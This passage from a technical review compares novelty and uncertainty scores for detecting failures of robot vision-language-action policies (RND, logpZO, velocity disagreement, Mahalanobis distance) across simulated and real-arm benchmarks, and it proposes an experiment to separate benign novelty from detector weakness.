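For exact velocity fields, this integral provably equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of action chunks. The fraction weights a disagreement by 0.25 at $s = 0.2$ and by 4 at $s = 0.8$, so differences count more when the chunk is nearly formed.

They fine-tuned SmolVLA, the model that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu also used, and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters household tasks. Success fell from 79% on the original tasks to 64% with rearranged objects, 60% with different lighting and 34% with a moved camera. The detectors judged 1,800 rollouts, all in altered scenes. On a real arm, the policy placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls or put a Lego brick in a drawer while unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan lay in the background. It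 succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts. RND-OE and logpZO were trained on the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, and the thresholds were set using 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on the real arm, all in familiar scenes.

| Setting | Score | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | RND-OE | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
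| LIBERO-Plus | logpZO | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Velocity disagreement | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Real arm | RND-OE | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Real arm | logpZO | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Real arm | Velocity disagreement | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The paper reports that RND-OE leaves 54% of successes unflagged on average, compared with 81% for velocity disagreement. These averages include Push-T, which uses a small policy trained from scratch and no altered scenes. RND-OE left 86% of successes unflagged there but only 35% and 40% on the two VLA tests, so its average understates how often it flags successes on VLAs.

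On the real arm, these rates mean that RND-OE flagged about 66 of the 67 failures and about 51 of the 85 successes, while velocity disagreement flagged about 40 failures and 11 successes. An operator who has to walk over to the robot at every alarm would prefer velocity disagreement, but it missed 40% of the failures. Correct alarms also came much earlier with RND-OE, after 16% of the maximum rollout length compared with 51% for velocity disagreement, which is why RND-OE has higher timestep-wise accuracy. On the drawer task, RND-OE also had higher balanced accuracy, at 0.67 compared with 0.60.

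Pretraining may explain why the second copy of the policy raises fewer false alarms. Both copies start from the same pretrained weights, so their outputs can match for a table with a pan on it even though no demonstration contained a pan. The random target network in RND lacks this shared pretraining. Shared pretraining could also explain the missed failures, because both copies inherit the same mistakes.

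On the researchers' graphics card, the policy took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk, and computing velocity disagreement with a second copy added 89. A leaner version added 32 milliseconds but lowered balanced accuracy by three points. When the researchers replaced the second copy with the policy itself, with random noise added to its weights, balanced accuracy on the real arm fell to 0.68, about the same as RND-OE's, even though they chose the noise level from dozens of combinations.

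None of these studies tests an ordinary autoencoder, but logpZO is a form of reconstruction error because it is computed with a single step of the flow. On the same inputs, its accuracy and false alarms were nearly the same as RND's.

### A simpler distance does about as well

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each. The tasks included stacking wooden blocks, nesting cups and a long sequence in a toy kitchen. They compared RND with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which treats the nominal features as one Gaussian cloud. For the token at position $j$, with feature vector $f_j$, nominal mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, it is

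$$(f_j - \mu_j)^\top\, \Sigma_j^{-1}\, (f_j - \mu_j)$$

The score is the largest value over all positions. Unlike a linear autoencoder, it ranks the two points in the earlier two-axis example correctly, because it divides each deviation by the variance in that direction. Computing it requires one pass over the demonstrations and no training.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six tasks. The last three rows are averages of the published per-task results.

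| Score | What it measures | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Last-layer tokens | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| logpZO | Last-layer tokens | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last-layer tokens | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Denoising loss | The planned chunk | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Chunk consistency | Change from the previous plan | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| No information | – | 0.53 | 0.43 |

RND and the Mahalanobis distance performed similarly on most tasks. Preparation took 153 minutes for RND and 70 for the Mahalanobis distance. Both totals include 67 minutes to compute the features for X-VLA, so training RND took 86 minutes and computing the mean and covariance took 3. Seligmann and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis distance as the default because it is simpler, and their results support this.

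The comparison may understate how well RND can do. The Mahalanobis distance had separate statistics for each token position, and pooling all positions made it much worse, lowering the area from 1.00 to 0.67 on X-VLA's kitchen task. RND shared one pair of networks among all positions and still scored 1.00 on that task, probably because a predictor can learn several separate clusters while a single Gaussian cannot. Using separate networks for each position might improve RND's results on other tasks, but training would take longer.

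The denoising loss is the reconstruction error from *Diff-DAgger*, adapted to flow matching and computed with 32 noise samples. Although it measures the planned movement and RND measures internal features, their averages are almost the same. Seligmann and colleagues found the denoising loss too slow for real-time use on these models. Chunk consistency compares the overlapping parts of two successive action chunks and does not use a novelty score. It had the highest average for both policies, but the Mahalanobis distance often gave earlier warnings, so Seligmann and colleagues combine the two and raise an alarm if either exceeds its threshold.

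Novelty predicted failure better in these tests than on LIBERO-Plus. Seligmann and colleagues mixed familiar layouts with unfamiliar ones, such as blocks in new colors or a shifted mixer. The policies failed in most of the unfamiliar layouts, so a score that only recognized unfamiliarity would predict failure fairly well.

The areas also don't account for the choice of threshold. Seligmann and colleagues set a threshold for the Mahalanobis distance using 20 successes drawn at random from test rollouts that included unfamiliar layouts. On the block task with π0.5, the distance then flagged none of the remaining successes and only 3% of the failures. They point out that with so few calibration rollouts, one outlier can raise the threshold a lot. A success in an unfamiliar layout could easily be such an outlier. Calibrating on these successes reduces false alarms, but it can make the detector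 miss nearly all failures.

### One detector for ten tasks

Lee and Har tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the position of objects, their appearance or the surrounding scene. Each change applies to four suites of ten tasks, and they ran 500 rollouts for each of the 12 combinations of change and suite. For each suite, they trained a single RND detector on 50 successful rollouts in unaltered scenes, only five per task, and used another 50 to set the threshold.

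RND had an average AUROC of 0.736 and a balanced accuracy of 0.630. PCA-kmeans did worse, at 0.625 and 0.568. Scores based on the policy's actions did better than both. The variance of several sampled chunks reached 0.814 and 0.712, and action-chunk entropy reached 0.843 and 0.706. Lee and Har's method had the best averages, 0.866 and 0.760. It adds small random changes to some of the policy's weights, generates a chunk with each of four altered copies and the original, and measures how much the five chunks differ.

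RND's average hides very uneven results. The table shows its AUROC for each combination.

| Task suite | Objects moved | New surroundings | Objects look different | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.815 | 0.927 | 0.968 | 0.903 |
| Object | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.598 |
| Goal | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.732 | 0.808 |
| Long tasks | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.736 |

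Lee and Har attribute the variation to benign novelty, since successful rollouts can also move away from the reference data. But the averages differ far more between suites than between kinds of change. Each suite has its own detector, trained on its own 50 rollouts, which may explain part of the variation. Five training rollouts per task may be enough for the spatial suite but too few for others. The highest value, 0.968, is also based on only 11 failures in 500 rollouts.

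On the object suite, RND's balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.52, which is chance level. In new surroundings, its correct alarms came 3.6% of the way into the rollout, probably at the robot's first decision, as on Push-T.

RND performed best of the five methods on a real arm. Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a green cup and put it in a box, and trained RND on 20 successful rollouts. They then tested it on 50 attempts with a black cup, 20 of which failed. RND reached an AUROC of 0.948 and a balanced accuracy of 0.908, compared with 0.862 and 0.825 for their own method. They suggest that novelty may correlate more closely with failure when a robot has a single task in a constrained setting.

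Every test rollout had a black cup, so a detector that reacted to the color would have flagged all 50 and had a balanced accuracy of 0.5. RND must have reacted to something that happened during the failures, and its correct alarms came on average 60% of the way through the rollout. The policy's last layer may have discarded the color, or RND's threshold may have been too high for the color to trigger an alarm. Either way, this test had little benign novelty for RND to mistake for failure.

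RND also had a practical advantage here because it needed no failed rollouts. Lee and Har chose the size of their random weight changes on 30 rollouts that included 10 failures, and the AUROC on those rollouts ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 depending on the size.

### Benign novelty or a weak detector

The false alarms on VLAs may occur because the scenes are new but harmless, because the inputs have too many dimensions, or because the predictor has too little data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* helps to separate these explanations because it sets its thresholds with calibration rollouts that the detector did not train on. If sparse data or high-dimensional inputs inflated the scores of familiar successes, they would also inflate the calibration scores, and the threshold would rise with them. With 20 calibration rollouts and a threshold at the 90th percentile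 of their scores, 10% to 14% of new successes in familiar scenes should trigger an alarm, regardless of the detector's quality. On Push-T, where the scenes did not change, RND-OE flagged 14%.

On LIBERO-Plus it flagged 65%, so most of those false alarms must come from benign novelty, meaning differences between the calibration scenes and the test scenes. Sparse data and long inputs may add to them by making the score react too strongly to small, harmless changes.

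The evidence that the amount of training data, the input length and the choice of features explain these results is mixed. The share of false alarms was about the same in simulation, where the RND-OE detector trained on demonstrations of 40 tasks, as on the real arm, where each detector trained on 100 demonstrations of a single task. More data from familiar scenes may not help much if the test scenes differ from all of them. Lee and Har's uneven results across suites suggest a shortage of data, though theirs was much more severe. The effect of input length is harder to judge because Push-T differs from the VLA tests in its policy and scenes as well as in its 66 input dimensions. Seligmann and colleagues' experiment with noise shows that the choice of features can matter a great deal, but both versions used last-layer features.

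Zhou and colleagues come closest to separating harmless change from other causes of alarms, because they reported the share of each kind of recording that triggered one. However, they tested *PATCH* on policies trained for one task each, not on VLAs.

| Score | Normal attempt | Clutter away from the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
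| RND on planned actions | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

PCA-kmeans, which looks at observations, raised almost no alarms in normal attempts but did so for most of the harmless changes, the pattern that benign novelty produces. RND on planned actions avoids most of these false alarms but misses obstacles. Zhou and colleagues label recordings by where the disturbance was, not by whether the policy succeeded, so the test does not fully show how well these scores predict failure.

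*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides little evidence on novelty scores. Its detector learns from labeled failures, and its main comparison leaves out RND. A diagram of the failures each method catches with π0.5 on simulated kitchen tasks does include RND-OE. *ActProbe* catches most of the failures that RND-OE catches, and some others. The diagram does not show false alarms.

A direct experiment would keep the policy and its test rollouts fixed and change only the detector. Each version's threshold would be set using the same successes in familiar scenes, so that all versions had the same false-alarm rate there. The experiment would then compare the share of successes each version flags in altered scenes and its AUROC for separating successes from failures in those scenes. The AUROC is needed because a detector that had become insensitive would also flag fewer successes.

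One version of the predictor would train on ten times as many rollouts from familiar scenes. If its false alarms fell, the original predictor had too little data. Another would shorten the long input by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. This roughly preserves the distances between inputs without favoring any particular information, so a drop in false alarms would suggest that the original input had too many dimensions. Last-layer tokens are also shorter, but they would not isolate the effect of dimension because they have lost details that the policy ignores. A third version would add successes from altered scenes to the training data. If only this version helped, the false alarms would be benign novelty in the strict sense, and more data from familiar scenes would not remove them.

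LIBERO-Plus could supply the rollouts for this experiment, because SmolVLA succeeds in 79% of attempts at the unaltered tasks and about half of attempts at the altered ones.
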